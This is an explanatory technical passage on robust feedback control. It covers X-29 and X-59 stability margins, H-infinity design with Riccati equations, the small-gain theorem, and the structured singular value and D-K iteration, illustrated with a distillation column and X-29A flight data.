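The digital controller at Mach 0.70 has a peak |S| of 1.8, slightly worse than Stein's figure, but it just meets the requirement of 6 dB and 45 degrees. Bode's integral alone therefore does not prove that the X-29 had to miss the requirement. At Mach 0.90, both controllers fall about 10 degrees short, which supports Stein's conclusion. The digital controller there has the phase margin he predicted but a much higher peak |S|, so it tolerates smaller combined errors in gain and phase than his idealised loop.

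### Where the 40 radians per second came from

Stein's result depends heavily on the available bandwidth because it is in the denominator of an exponent. He attributed the value of 40 to the first bending mode of a fighter-sized fuselage and to flight computers that sampled 80 times a second. Grauer checked both against NASA's records. The X-29's bending modes began at about 70 radians per second. The computer alternated between pitch and the lateral axes, so each control law ran only 40 times a second, which was still fast enough for the motions in question.

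Grauer found that the value was about right, but for a different reason. The hydraulic actuators begin to lag at 20.2 radians per second. In the backup controller at Mach 0.70, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 radians per second. The pitch sensor and the notch filters, which suppress structural vibration, cut it to about 16, and the phase margin dropped from 40 to 25 degrees. The designers then added a lead network, a filter that advances the signal's phase to offset the lag. It raised the available bandwidth to about 40 and brought the phase margin back to 39 degrees. Grauer integrated ln|S| numerically at all three stages and got 9.5872 each time, which is π times the unstable pole of 3.0517.

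Stein described the available bandwidth as a constraint that the hardware sets before anyone designs a controller, but Grauer concludes that it also depends on the controller. They are partly measuring different things, since Stein meant the range over which the loop follows its model, while Grauer fitted the idealised curve to the calculated |S|. Even so, Stein's formula is hard to apply before the control law exists. Grauer thinks an engineer at that stage would probably have used the actuator's 20 radians per second. The formula then gives a peak of 3.0 and a guaranteed phase margin of 19 degrees, both much worse than the values for the aircraft that flew.

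### Measuring margins in flight

The X-29 team compensated for thin margins by measuring them. Gera (1986), in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*, describes the method. The pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies, and the aircraft radioed its control signals to the ground. The pitch controller adds all its feedback signals together at one point, so engineers could compute the whole loop's frequency response from the signals on either side of that point and read off the gain and phase margins. (The lateral axes have several interacting loops and need the multivariable margins that Burken (1992), in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, applied to the X-29's flight data.)

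Over the first seven months, the measured margins stayed within 1.5 dB and 3 degrees of the predictions. If flight data differed unexpectedly from prediction, the test team stopped flying faster or higher until they understood why. The frequency response was also a better guide to stability than estimates of individual aerodynamic coefficients, which the team had trouble extracting from the data. At 30 radians per second and above, the pilot's input was too weak to measure the frequency response reliably. The upper gain margin at Mach 0.90 lies at 26 radians per second, just inside the usable range.

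Good measurements also changed what the engineers required. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, explain that the original designers had favoured robustness over handling because they did not trust their models. Pilots found the aircraft sluggish in pitch. Once flight tests had validated or corrected the models, Bosworth and Cox adjusted four gains to make the response quicker. Their optimiser added a penalty of 10,000 to the objective function for any design with less than 6 dB of gain margin or 40 degrees of phase margin, and they could vary these limits to measure the trade-off between margin and handling.

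Gain and phase margins cover only part of the risk, because they describe small motions. Actuators have a maximum speed, and an unstable aircraft whose actuators reach it may diverge even though the linear loop is stable. Stein simulated his idealised X-29 loop with such a limit. Small commands produced the expected response, but a command only slightly larger than the first to reach the limit sent the simulated aircraft out of control. He connects this to the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype on landing in February 1989. The Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29, and according to press reports at the time, its control laws became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum rate.

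### The X-59 and the argument for relief

NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the X-59 to find out how people in towns react to a quieter sonic boom. The programme began with the generic military margins. As the simulation models improved, the engineers found those margins hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope.

Grauer examined 203 flight conditions at the weight and balance that include the most unstable cases. The worst unstable pole is 3.1 radians per second, and the structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second. Both figures are about half of Stein's for the X-29. This leaves a narrower band for control and rules out the lead network that helped the X-29's backup controller.

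An available bandwidth of 33 radians per second proved too optimistic for the X-59. It is more than ten times the unstable pole of 3.1, which would make the aircraft safe by Stein's rule of thumb, and with Ω₁ = 3 his formula gives a peak of about 1.5. Grauer then tried 25, based on the actuator that the X-59 shares with the X-29, and found that this was also too optimistic. He next fitted the formula to all 203 models. The average curve has Ω₁ = 13.0 and Ωₐ = 23.3, which gives a peak of about 2.65 at the worst pole, while curves drawn below and above the data give 2.3 and 3.6. Fits to a single flight condition were unreliable, since two versions of the method gave available bandwidths of 15.7 and 31.1.

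A peak of 2.65 guarantees a phase margin of only 22 degrees. Grauer calculated the actual margins, found them considerably larger, and judged them acceptable, although his maps of the flight envelope still include contours at 5 dB and 30 degrees, below the generic requirement. He concludes that Stein's calculation is useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise to set them. He prefers conventional methods, including linear models, multivariable analysis and many randomised simulations.

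The argument for lowering the requirement was that the generic levels are meant to cover an aircraft's whole life. An engineering analysis then set lower levels suited to the X-59 and its mission. Townsend and Raymond list years of wear, differences between production aircraft, inconsistent maintenance and accumulated modifications as factors that use up margin in a fleet. The lower levels are reasonable because these factors affect a research aircraft with a short test programme much less.

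Model error is the exception, because a new shape has more of it than a production aircraft. This is why the X-29's designers put robustness first. The life-cycle argument therefore justifies a lower margin only if someone reduces the model error by other means, as the X-29 team did with in-flight measurements and its rule about stopping. Bode's integral can show that the given hardware can't achieve a better margin, but not that the aircraft can do without one. If the better margin is necessary, the right decision is to change the aircraft or not fly it. The relief also would not apply to a production fleet of the same design, whose margins would again have to allow for wear, tolerances and modifications.

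## H-infinity control: designing against the worst bounded disturbance

In H-infinity control, the designer specifies how far the plant may depart from its model at each frequency, then searches for a controller that provably keeps the loop stable for every plant within those limits.

### Zames's proposal of 1981

The approach began with George Zames of McGill University, who argued in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981) that the classical design methods solve a different mathematical problem from LQG. LQG assumes one disturbance with a known power spectrum, but in practice an engineer often knows only a set to which the disturbance belongs. In audio equipment, for instance, the disturbance is often a narrow-band signal somewhere between 20 and 20,000 Hz, rather than one broad signal covering the whole range.

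Zames also objected that the H2 norm of two systems in series can exceed the product of their separate norms. For example, when one of the lightly damped masses from the first section (damping 0.1) drives another identical one, the pair has an H2 norm of 15.9, although each mass has a norm of 2.2 and the product of the two is 5. The H-infinity norm of a series connection never exceeds the product of the separate norms, which here is 10 × 10 = 100. In a feedback loop, the rest of the loop multiplies any error in the plant model, so the designer needs a norm that obeys this product rule to bound the effect of the error. Zames chose worst-case methods for this reason, and did not claim that they describe uncertainty more faithfully than average-case methods.

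Zames minimised ‖WS‖∞, the peak of the sensitivity function S multiplied by a frequency-dependent weight W. Without the weight, a controller that does nothing would already be optimal for a stable plant. It gives a peak of 1, and no controller can do better, because no real loop responds to arbitrarily fast signals and S therefore tends to 1 at high frequencies. A weight such as W(s) = k/(s + k) counts errors slower than about k radians per second almost in full and discounts faster ones.

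Some plants limit how small this can be. If the plant has a zero at s = β in the right half-plane, then L(β) = 0 and S(β) = 1 for every stabilizing controller. A stable transfer function is at least as large somewhere on the imaginary axis as at any point to the right of it, so

‖WS‖∞ ≥ |W(β)| = k/(k + β).

With k = β = 1, no controller can reduce the worst weighted error by more than half. Zames showed that for a stable plant without such zeros, a designer with an exact model can make the weighted sensitivity arbitrarily small. He added that filters optimal in this sense were known to be very sensitive to plant uncertainty. The simplest form of his problem therefore had the same weakness as LQG.

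### Model error as an unknown block

The remedy was to treat the model error itself as a system inside the loop. Engineers call this system Δ and assume only that it is stable and that ‖Δ‖∞ < 1. There are two common ways to attach it to the nominal model P:

additive error: P + WΔ
multiplicative error: P(1 + WΔ)

The weight W now describes how far the designer trusts the model at each frequency. In the additive form, |W(jω)| is the largest error at frequency ω. In the multiplicative form, it is the largest error as a fraction of the model's response. A multiplicative weight of 0.1 at low frequencies means that the model is accurate to within 10 percent there. Where this weight exceeds 1, the plant might respond in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the model is no use for control. At each frequency, the possible plant responses fill a disc, like the discs that enclosed the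 motor with an unknown delay.

Next the designer separates Δ from everything known. Let M be the transfer function from Δ's output, round the rest of the loop, back to Δ's input. With multiplicative error, the output of Δ passes through W and adds to the control signal. It then travels through the plant and the controller and returns as −WL/(1 + L) times itself. So M = −WT, where

T = L/(1 + L) = 1 − S

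is called the complementary sensitivity function. With additive error, M = −WCS, where C is the controller. Matni and Hsu, in *A Whirlwind Tour of Robust Control*, derive the corresponding M for several kinds of error, including an error in the matrix A of a state-space model. In every case the question of robust stability becomes the same one: is the loop formed by M and Δ stable for every allowed Δ?

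### The small-gain theorem

By the small-gain theorem, the answer is yes for a stable M if and only if ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves both directions for plants with one input and one output.

Suppose first that ‖M‖∞ ≤ 1. On each trip round the loop, a sine wave of frequency ω is multiplied by M(jω)Δ(jω), whose magnitude is below 1. The Nyquist curve of MΔ therefore lies inside the unit circle and cannot touch or encircle the critical point, which is +1 here because this loop has no sign reversal. Since M and Δ are both stable, the closed loop is stable by Nyquist's criterion. Matni and Hsu use an argument without frequency responses: when the gain of M is below 1, the series 1 + MΔ + (MΔ)² + … converges like a geometric series, and its sum is the response of the closed loop. This argument also covers a Δ that changes over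 time.

For the converse, suppose that |M(jω₀)| > 1 at some frequency ω₀. Define

δ₀ = 1/M(jω₀),

a complex number of magnitude below 1. A gain of |δ₀| followed by a suitable delay is a stable system whose response at ω₀ is exactly δ₀. Use it as Δ. Then M(jω₀)Δ(jω₀) = 1, a sine wave at ω₀ returns unchanged after every trip, and the loop oscillates for ever. The allowed set therefore contains a plant that the controller cannot stabilize.

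The small-gain methods of the 1960s, to which Zames had contributed, established only that their condition was sufficient. Doyle's 1996 history credits robust control with showing that, for a particular set of plants, the condition is also necessary. Because the test is exact for that set, any conservatism comes from the set itself.

NASA's lecture works through an example with the plant 5/(s + 2) and the multiplicative weight W = (s + 2)/(0.01s + 20). The model is good to 10 percent at low frequencies, and the error grows above 2 radians per second and reaches 100 percent near 20. Two controllers of the same type, each combining the error with its accumulated total, give these results:

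| | Slower controller | Faster controller |
|---|---|---|
| Loop bandwidth | 6 rad/s | 30 rad/s |
| Phase margin | 91° | 76° |
| Peak of \|WT\| | 0.3 | 1.42 |
| Stable for the whole set? | yes | no |

The faster loop fails because it relies on the model at frequencies where the model may be wrong by more than 100 percent. It fails even though both loops have phase margins far above the military requirement of 45 degrees and its own gain can rise without limit.

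The proof also shows how to construct a plant that the faster controller fails to stabilize. The peak of |WT| is at 199 radians per second, and the Δ constructed there has a gain of 0.70. Multiplied by the weight, it makes the plant respond about seven times as strongly as the model predicts at that frequency, with nearly 90 degrees of extra lag. An engineer can ask whether an unmodelled resonance could do that. If not, the weight was too large. NASA also recommends putting the constructed error into a detailed nonlinear simulation.

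For plants with several inputs and outputs, the theorem holds with the largest singular value of the matrix M(jω), the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, in place of |M(jω)|. NASA's example is a simplified spinning satellite whose loop tolerates arbitrary relative errors at the plant's inputs only up to a size of 0.0995, or about 10 percent. These errors include ones in which the command to one actuator leaks into another. The structured singular value is the right tool when the designer knows that several separate errors occur, each in its own place.

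### The bound gamma on a plant with one state

The remaining task is to find a controller that makes an H-infinity norm small. A plant with a single state shows how this works:

dx/dt = x + u + w.

It is unstable without control, w is the disturbance, and the controller measures x exactly. The signal to keep small is the pair z = (x, u), so both error and effort count. The designer picks a number γ and asks for a controller that keeps the energy of z below γ² times the energy of w, whatever w is. For γ > 1, let X be the positive solution of

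2X + 1 − (1 − 1/γ²)X² = 0

and apply u = −Xx. To see why this works, consider V = Xx². Along any trajectory, and for any u and w, the equation for X gives

dV/dt + x² + u² − γ²w² = (u + Xx)² − γ²(w − Xx/γ²)².

Choosing u = −Xx removes the first square and leaves a right-hand side that cannot be positive. Because V is never negative, integrating over time from rest shows that the energy of z is at most γ² times the energy of w. X is therefore a certificate of this bound for every disturbance, and anyone can check that it solves the equation. Tedrake derives the general case in the same way and points out that the most damaging disturbance is w = Xx/γ², which pushes the state further in the direction it has already gone.

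With a feedback gain k, the actual worst-case amplification is √(1 + k²)/(k − 1), and a very slow disturbance produces it.

| Bound γ | Feedback gain | Worst-case amplification | Smallest destabilising model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 2.41 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 4.05 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1.01 | 102 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

When γ is infinite, the term 1/γ² vanishes, and the equation and gain become those of the linear-quadratic regulator. Reducing γ raises the gain and lowers the worst-case amplification, but it also raises the average cost. γ is only an upper bound on the amplification. At γ = 2 the controller achieves 1.55, and the linear-quadratic regulator, at 1.85, already satisfied the bound. At γ = 1 the quadratic term disappears, and the only solution, X = −1/2, is negative and so gives no guarantee. The amplification therefore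 approaches 1 only as the gain goes to infinity.

The last column applies the small-gain theorem to the same loop. Suppose that w is not an outside disturbance but the effect of two errors in the model, so that the true plant is

dx/dt = (1 + δ₁)x + (1 + δ₂)u.

The smallest pair (δ₁, δ₂) that destabilises the loop has a size, √(δ₁² + δ₂²), of one over the worst-case amplification. With the gain of 2.41, that pair is δ₁ = 0.21 and δ₂ = −0.50. The plant then diverges 21 percent faster than the model predicts and the actuator is half as strong as modelled, which puts a closed-loop pole at 1.21 − 2.41 × 0.50 = 0. With the gain of 3.10, the smallest destabilising pair is a plant that diverges 20 percent faster and an actuator that loses 61 percent of its strength.

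This also explains why the amplification cannot be below 1. A controller with a lower amplification would keep the loop stable under every error of size 1, including δ₂ = −1, which represents a dead actuator. But no controller can stabilize an unstable plant through a dead actuator.

### Two Riccati equations and a coupling condition

Real plants have many states, and sensors measure only some of them. Early solutions to the H-infinity problem used the theory of analytic functions and operators. A general procedure existed by 1984, but it needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers with many states. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, replaced those equations with two of the same size as the plant.

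Their plant, in a normalised form, is

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, y = C₂x + v,

and the signal to keep small is the pair z = (C₁x, u). The disturbance w and the sensor noise v are both unknown, and the bound has to hold for the worst combination of the two. The plant model includes the designer's weights. To express that disturbances are mostly slow, for example, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare model the disturbance as the output of a filter whose input is an arbitrary signal of bounded energy. The two equations are

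AᵀX + XA + X(γ⁻²B₁B₁ᵀ − B₂B₂ᵀ)X + C₁ᵀC₁ = 0

AY + YAᵀ + Y(γ⁻²C₁ᵀC₁ − C₂ᵀC₂)Y + B₁B₁ᵀ = 0.

A controller that achieves a norm below γ exists exactly when the first equation has a stabilizing solution X with no negative eigenvalues, the second has a solution Y of the same kind, and the largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ². The first condition means that a controller that measures the whole state can achieve the bound. The second is the corresponding condition for estimation, and the third couples the first two.

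LQG needs no coupling condition, because its regulator and filter can be designed separately. As γ goes to infinity, the γ⁻² terms drop out, the equations become those of LQG, the coupling condition always holds, and the controller becomes the LQG controller. For finite γ it still contains a filter that runs a copy of the model, with two differences. The copy includes the worst-case disturbance, γ⁻²B₁ᵀX times the estimated state, as if it were really acting. The filter's gain is also chosen to estimate the control signal that the full-state law would apply, so it depends on what the designer wants to keep small. A Kalman filter gives the same state estimate whatever its purpose. (The equations are also those of a game in which the controller and the disturbance are opponents.)

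There is no formula for the smallest achievable γ. The designer picks a value, solves both equations, checks the conditions, and lowers γ if they hold or raises it if they fail. Doyle and colleagues note that this is unsurprising, since even computing the H-infinity norm of a given system requires a search, whereas the H2 norm follows from a linear equation.

The plant with one state shows how much the coupling condition can matter. If the sensor now reports y = x + v, the equation for Y is identical to the one for X, so X = Y and the coupling condition reduces to X < γ. At γ = 2 both equations have the acceptable solution 3.10, which exceeds γ, so no controller achieves the bound. The condition holds only when γ exceeds the positive root of γ² − 2γ − 2 = 0, which is 1 + √3, or about 2.73, compared with a limit of 1 for a perfect sensor.

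The LQG controller for the same noisy plant has a worst-case amplification of 5.37, about twice the best possible. As γ approaches 2.73, the H-infinity controller approaches u = −2.73y, which does no filtering. White sensor noise would then drive the actuator with unlimited power. A controller that is best against the worst signal of bounded energy can therefore be useless on average. To avoid this, designers can stop the search at a somewhat larger γ or add a weight that penalises fast control action.

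### One norm for disturbances and model error

Kwakernaak (1982) wrote in *A condition for robust stabilizability* that it was still partly an open question how to design a controller that was robustly stable and also met other objectives. The H-infinity norm offered an answer because it could express both kinds of requirement. In *Feedback, minimax sensitivity, and optimal robustness*, Zames and Francis (1983) measured sensitivity to disturbances and robustness to plant errors in the same weighted norm. A designer can include both requirements in z, keeping W₁S small to reject disturbances and W₂T small to tolerate model error. The two requirements compete because S + T = 1 at every frequency. The usual compromise is to make S small at low frequencies, where disturbances are strong and the model is good, and T small at high frequencies, where the model is poor.

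Designing for the worst case is a natural choice for model error but harder to defend for noise. Model error is a fixed property of the plant, and a control loop that is unstable for one possible plant will fail if that plant is the real one. Communication theory and Kalman filtering treat noise as random because most real disturbances spread their power over many frequencies. The H-infinity norm instead measures the response to noise concentrated entirely at the frequency the system amplifies most.

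Doyle conceded in his 1996 account that robust stability was the main reason for developing H-infinity methods, and that the worst-case treatment of disturbances came with it. "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything," he wrote. In his view, treating noise as adversarial would seem misguided if it did not allow noise and model error to be handled together. The compromise provided robust performance, a guarantee that the loop both remains stable and rejects disturbances well for every plant in the set.

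Several groups tried to undo the compromise by returning to random noise while keeping worst-case plants. This problem, known as robust H2 control, is to bound the average response to white noise for the worst plant in the set. According to Doyle, work by Stoorvogel, Feron and others in the early 1990s produced such bounds. H-infinity methods kept an advantage because their tests were necessary as well as sufficient, and equally strong results seemed out of reach when random noise was combined with worst-case plants.

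Fernando Paganini's 1996 Caltech thesis avoided this problem by describing white noise without probability. Paganini used statistical tests of whiteness to define a set of signals that look like typical noise, then considered the worst signal in that set. A sine wave at the system's weakest frequency fails such a test, so the calculation excludes it. Paganini treated both the noise and the plant error as members of sets, so the same worst-case mathematics covers both. The result is a convex condition at each frequency, which computers can check efficiently.

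Doyle judged that this essentially closed the cycle of research that had begun with the robustness of LQG. The claim holds better for analysis than for design. An engineer can use Paganini's condition to assess how well a given controller rejects white noise across a set of plants, but Doyle acknowledged that some questions about synthesis (computing the controller) remained open.

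## A distillation column: structured uncertainty and mu-synthesis

A basic H-infinity design puts all the model error into a single block Δ, but real errors usually arise in separate places, such as two valves that each deliver slightly the wrong flow. In *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (1988), Skogestad, Morari and Doyle used a distillation column to show how much it matters where the errors enter.

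### A column with one easy and one hard direction

A distillation column separates a mixture by repeatedly boiling and condensing it on a stack of trays. The lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. In this example the feed contains equal amounts of both, and each product should be 99 percent pure. The controller adjusts the reflux L, which is condensed liquid returned to the top, and the boilup V, which is vapour produced at the bottom.

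Let L and V stand for changes in these flows as fractions of the feed, and y and x for the resulting changes in the light component's share of the top and bottom products, in percentage points. With time in minutes, the model is

y = (87.8 L − 86.4 V)/(75s + 1)
x = (108.2 L − 109.6 V)/(75s + 1).

Raising the reflux alone by 1 percent of the feed eventually moves y by 0.88 points and x by 1.08. Less product leaves at the top, so more of the light component leaves at the bottom. Raising both flows by 1 percent leaves the product flows unchanged and moves each composition by only 0.014 points, making both products slightly purer. The largest gain in any direction is 141.7 times the smallest. This ratio is called the condition number, and a plant with a high one is called ill-conditioned.

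### The controller that inverts the model

To make both products purer at once, a controller has to apply large inputs in the weak direction. The obvious design multiplies the measured errors by the inverse of the gain matrix. This looks ideal on the nominal model, where each composition follows its own command with a time constant of 1.43 minutes and doesn't disturb the other. Each channel behaves like the loop 0.7/s, which has a phase margin of 90 degrees and stays stable however much its gain is raised.

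Suppose the operator asks for 99.01 percent purity at the top and no change at the bottom. The inverse gives an increase of 0.399 percent of the feed in reflux and 0.394 percent in boilup. Only the difference, 0.005 percent, changes the product flows. If the reflux valve delivers 20 percent more than commanded and the boilup valve 20 percent less, the difference becomes 0.164 percent, about 32 times the intended amount. Without further correction, the top composition would rise by 0.148 percentage points instead of 0.010, and the bottom composition, which should stay the same, would change by 0.17 points.

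If E is the diagonal matrix of the two valve errors, 0.2 and −0.2, the output is (I + GEG⁻¹) times the intended output. The diagonal entries of GEG⁻¹ are 13.8 and −13.8, so a 20 percent error at the input becomes an error of about 1,380 percent at the output.

Feedback eventually corrects the mistake. In the simulation by Skogestad and colleagues, a command to change the top composition by one unit drove both compositions to about six units before they settled at 1 and 0. The loop never came near instability, since its poles moved only from −0.7 to −0.84 and −0.56 per minute, so an engineer who checked only stability would have approved this controller.

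The same simulations also test two alternatives. The first uses two separate single-loop controllers, one per product. Valve errors hardly affect them because their gain is not especially high in any direction, but they respond slowly in the weak direction, with a time constant of 30 minutes compared with 0.21 minutes in the strong one. The second controls the distillate flow directly in place of the reflux. The plant is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but an error in the boilup no longer changes the product flows. The largest entry of GEG⁻¹ falls to 0.22, and the inverse controller works almost as well with the valve errors as without them.

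### Defining the structured singular value

A simulation tests one combination of errors, and the engineer has to guess which combination is the worst. The structured singular value, written μ or mu, replaces the guess with a calculation. As in the previous section, let M be the transfer function that the errors see around the rest of the loop. The designer now states a block structure for Δ. Separate errors sit in separate blocks on the diagonal, and all other entries are zero. At each frequency,

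μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with this structure for which I − MΔ is singular),

where size means the largest singular value. If no such Δ exists, μ is zero. The loop is stable for every structured Δ of size below 1 exactly when μ(M(jω)) is at most 1 at all frequencies. Safonov and Fan trace the idea to Safonov, who in 1980 gave a symbol to the smallest destabilising size. Doyle introduced its reciprocal in 1982, with the name and the Greek letter.

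If Δ may be any matrix, μ equals the largest singular value of M. If Δ is a single number times the identity, μ is the magnitude of M's largest eigenvalue. Ben Recht illustrates the gap between the two in *Structured Uncertainties* (2026) with a matrix whose eigenvalues are both 1/2 and whose largest singular value is about 250. Take

M = [[0.5, 250], [c, 0.5]],

with a small number c in the lower left corner. An arbitrary Δ can contain a leak from the first channel into the second. A leak of 0.004 is enough, because 1 − 250 × 0.004 = 0 and I − MΔ becomes singular.

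With independent errors δ₁ and δ₂ in the two channels and no leak, the condition for singularity is

(1 − 0.5δ₁)(1 − 0.5δ₂) = 250c δ₁δ₂.

For c = 0 this requires one of the errors to equal 2, so μ is 0.5 and the loop tolerates errors 500 times larger than the leak. For c = 0.001 the δ₁δ₂ terms cancel, leaving δ₁ + δ₂ = 2. Two errors of size 1 satisfy this, so μ is 1. An entry 250,000 times smaller than its neighbour therefore halves the tolerance. Testing one channel at a time would miss this, because the first channel still tolerates errors up to 2 when δ₂ = 0.

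NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value* (2025) has a dynamic example of the same kind, a loop whose second input strongly affects its first output. Each channel alone has a 90-degree phase margin, and the loop tolerates large gain and phase errors in both channels together. If errors may also couple the channels, a perturbation of size 0.196 can destabilise the loop. The lecture leaves the engineer to decide whether such coupling is physically possible.

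Uncertainty is also structured when a known parameter has an uncertain value. NASA compares two controllers for a plant with a lightly damped vibration at 13 radians per second. One uses a notch filter tuned to that vibration and has a phase margin of 65 degrees. The other reduces its gain at high frequencies and has a phase margin of 55 degrees. The notch controller can lose stability if the vibration's frequency and damping shift by about 3.7 percent, while the other tolerates shifts of about 63 percent.

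### Scaling as a change of units

The definition of μ is no recipe for computing it, and exact computation is intractable in general. Engineers rely on an upper bound. Choose a matrix D that commutes with every allowed Δ, so that DΔ = ΔD. For separate channels, D is diagonal with one positive number per channel. Then

det(I − DMD⁻¹Δ) = det(I − MΔ),

so M and DMD⁻¹ become singular for exactly the same errors and have the same μ. The largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ is therefore an upper bound on μ for every such D, and the engineer looks for the D that makes it smallest. In effect, D changes the units in which each channel's signals are expressed.

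In the example with c = 0.001, let r be the ratio of the two scales. The off-diagonal entries become 250r and 0.001/r. At r = 0.002 both equal 0.5, the largest singular value drops from 250 to 1, and the bound equals μ. If Δ may be any full matrix, only multiples of the identity commute with every such Δ, so scaling cannot lower the bound.

Finding the best D is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it reliably. For complex errors in at most three full blocks, the best bound equals μ. A block made of one number repeated along the diagonal counts as two, so the general condition is 2s + f ≤ 3 for s repeated-number blocks and f full blocks (Lall, 2001, *Summary and conclusions*).

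### The mu values for the column

The column's problem was poor performance, but μ as defined so far tests only stability. In 1982 Doyle, Wall and Stein found a way to test both. The designer adds to Δ a fictitious block that feeds the weighted error back to the command. If some plant in the set amplified commands into errors by more than the permitted factor, a fictitious block of size below 1 would destabilise the loop. Good performance for every plant is therefore equivalent to stability with the extra block.

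Skogestad and colleagues allowed each flow an error of 20 percent for slow changes, growing to 100 percent at about 1 radian per minute, which leaves room for a delay of about a minute. They asked for a response roughly as fast as a time constant of 20 minutes and for errors never amplified more than twofold. A value below 1 meets the requirement in the column heading:

| Flows used for control | Controller | Performance, no errors | Stability, all errors | Performance, all errors |
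|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup | inverse | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup | two single loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Reflux and boilup | mu-synthesis | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Distillate and boilup | inverse | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Distillate and boilup | inverse, lower gain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The inverse controller on reflux and boilup passes the first two tests comfortably but fails the third by a wide margin, with a value of 5.78. This means that even if the assumed errors shrank by that factor, to about 3.5 percent for slow changes, the worst response could still be 5.78 times worse than permitted. Lowering the controller's gain improves the value only to 3.3. For a plant with one input and one output, a controller that passes the first two tests comes close to passing the third, which partly explains why classical designers seldom treated it as a separate question.

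The result depends on how the uncertainty is structured. With distillate and boilup, the inverse controller's μ rises from 0.97 to about 4.1 if the designer assumes that an error in each valve also affects the other flow. With reflux and boilup, moving the same percentage error from the plant's input to its output lowers μ from 5.78 to 0.96. A designer who treats the four gains as independently uncertain would conclude that errors above 0.7 percent could make the gain matrix singular and the column uncontrollable. In a real column the gains vary together, and the matrix never becomes singular in this way.

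Leaving an error out of the model can also mislead. When Skogestad and colleagues added 35 percent uncertainty in the column's time constants, the stability value of the inverse controller on reflux and boilup rose from 0.53 to 4.77, so its stability was no longer guaranteed. The mu-synthesis controller's value rose from 0.72 to 0.99. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, showed that stability is guaranteed for larger errors by tests that use the error's structure than by tests based on size alone. He also warned that the range over which a model holds is rarely written down, since "there is no 'truth in modelling' law in systems theory".

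### D-K iteration

Mu-synthesis means searching for the controller K with the lowest peak value of μ. The standard method, D-K iteration, works on the scaled upper bound and improves the scales D and the controller K in turn. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Set D to the identity and compute the H-infinity controller for the plant with its uncertainty and performance weights.
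2. Keep that controller fixed. At each frequency on a grid, find the D that minimises the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹.
3. Fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to those values, because the next step needs a dynamic system.
4. Attach the fitted D and its inverse to the plant's error channels and compute the H-infinity controller for this scaled plant.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the peak no longer falls.

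Engineers know how to solve both halves. Finding the best D and K together is not a convex problem, however, so the iteration can settle on a local optimum that is not the best pair overall. It can even stop at a point that is not a local optimum. For example, minimising |a + b| + 3|a − b| one variable at a time can stop at a = b = 1, where the value is 2. Changing either variable alone raises the value, but moving both towards zero lowers it to 0. NASA calls the lack of a convergence guarantee the procedure's most serious limitation, but adds that the procedure appears to work well on many engineering problems.

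One of the lecture's examples resembles the column, with five interacting channels and actuators whose gains may be off by a third. The peak of μ fell from 22 to 10.6, then to 3.9, and was 1.91 when the run reached its limit of twelve rounds, still above the target of 1. The process model has no states, but the controller had 80 because every round builds the fitted scales into it. Reducing the controller to five states gave similar performance.

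The other example is a flexible rocket whose first bending frequency is uncertain by about 3 percent. An H-infinity controller designed without accounting for that uncertainty cancelled the bending mode and tolerated only 0.76 times the assumed error. Five rounds of D-K iteration reduced the peak of μ from 1.107 to 0.983, and the resulting controller tolerated 2.48 times the assumed error. A controller shaped by hand tolerated almost 16 times the assumed error, so robustness to this error did not require mu-synthesis. The hand-shaped controller had not been optimised for the same performance weights, however, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better overall.

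Skogestad and colleagues computed the column's controller with a simplified version of the procedure, so its μ value of 1.06 is not quite the lowest possible. They expected that engineers would rarely install a μ-optimal controller as computed, because the weights cannot capture many practical concerns. They valued μ mainly for analysis, and the optimal controller as an estimate of the best that any linear controller could do. *Mu-Optimal LV-Control of Distillation Columns* (Skogestad and Lundström, 1990) reports that simpler, single-loop controllers on reflux and boilup could perform acceptably on seven example columns if measurement delays were not too long. *Two-Degree-of-Freedom Controller Design for an Ill-Conditioned Distillation Process Using μ-Synthesis* (Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle, 1999) presents a controller that met every objective for a 1991 benchmark version of the column.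 The design required approximating the benchmark's specifications as frequency-dependent weights.

### Scaled margins on the X-29A

Such predictions could be compared with flight data from the X-29A, whose roll and yaw loops interact. Burken computed the smallest singular value of I + HG, where HG is the loop's transfer matrix at the actuator commands. For a single loop, this number is the distance from the Nyquist curve to −1. Here it measures how close the two loops together are to instability. Burken used the matrix unchanged for the unscaled prediction, then chose a diagonal matrix D at each frequency to make the number as large as possible for the scaled prediction.

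At Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet, a ground computer sent a 45-second frequency sweep by radio into the roll axis and then into the yaw axis. Pilots could not supply these inputs themselves, because the interconnected controls prevented them from exciting one axis independently. The results at the normal feedback gain were:

| | Smallest singular value | Gain change tolerated in both loops | Phase change tolerated in both loops |
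|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled prediction | about 0.65 | −4 to +8.5 dB | ±35° |
| Scaled prediction | close to the flight value | – | – |
| Flight | 0.72 | −4.8 to +11.5 dB | ±41° |

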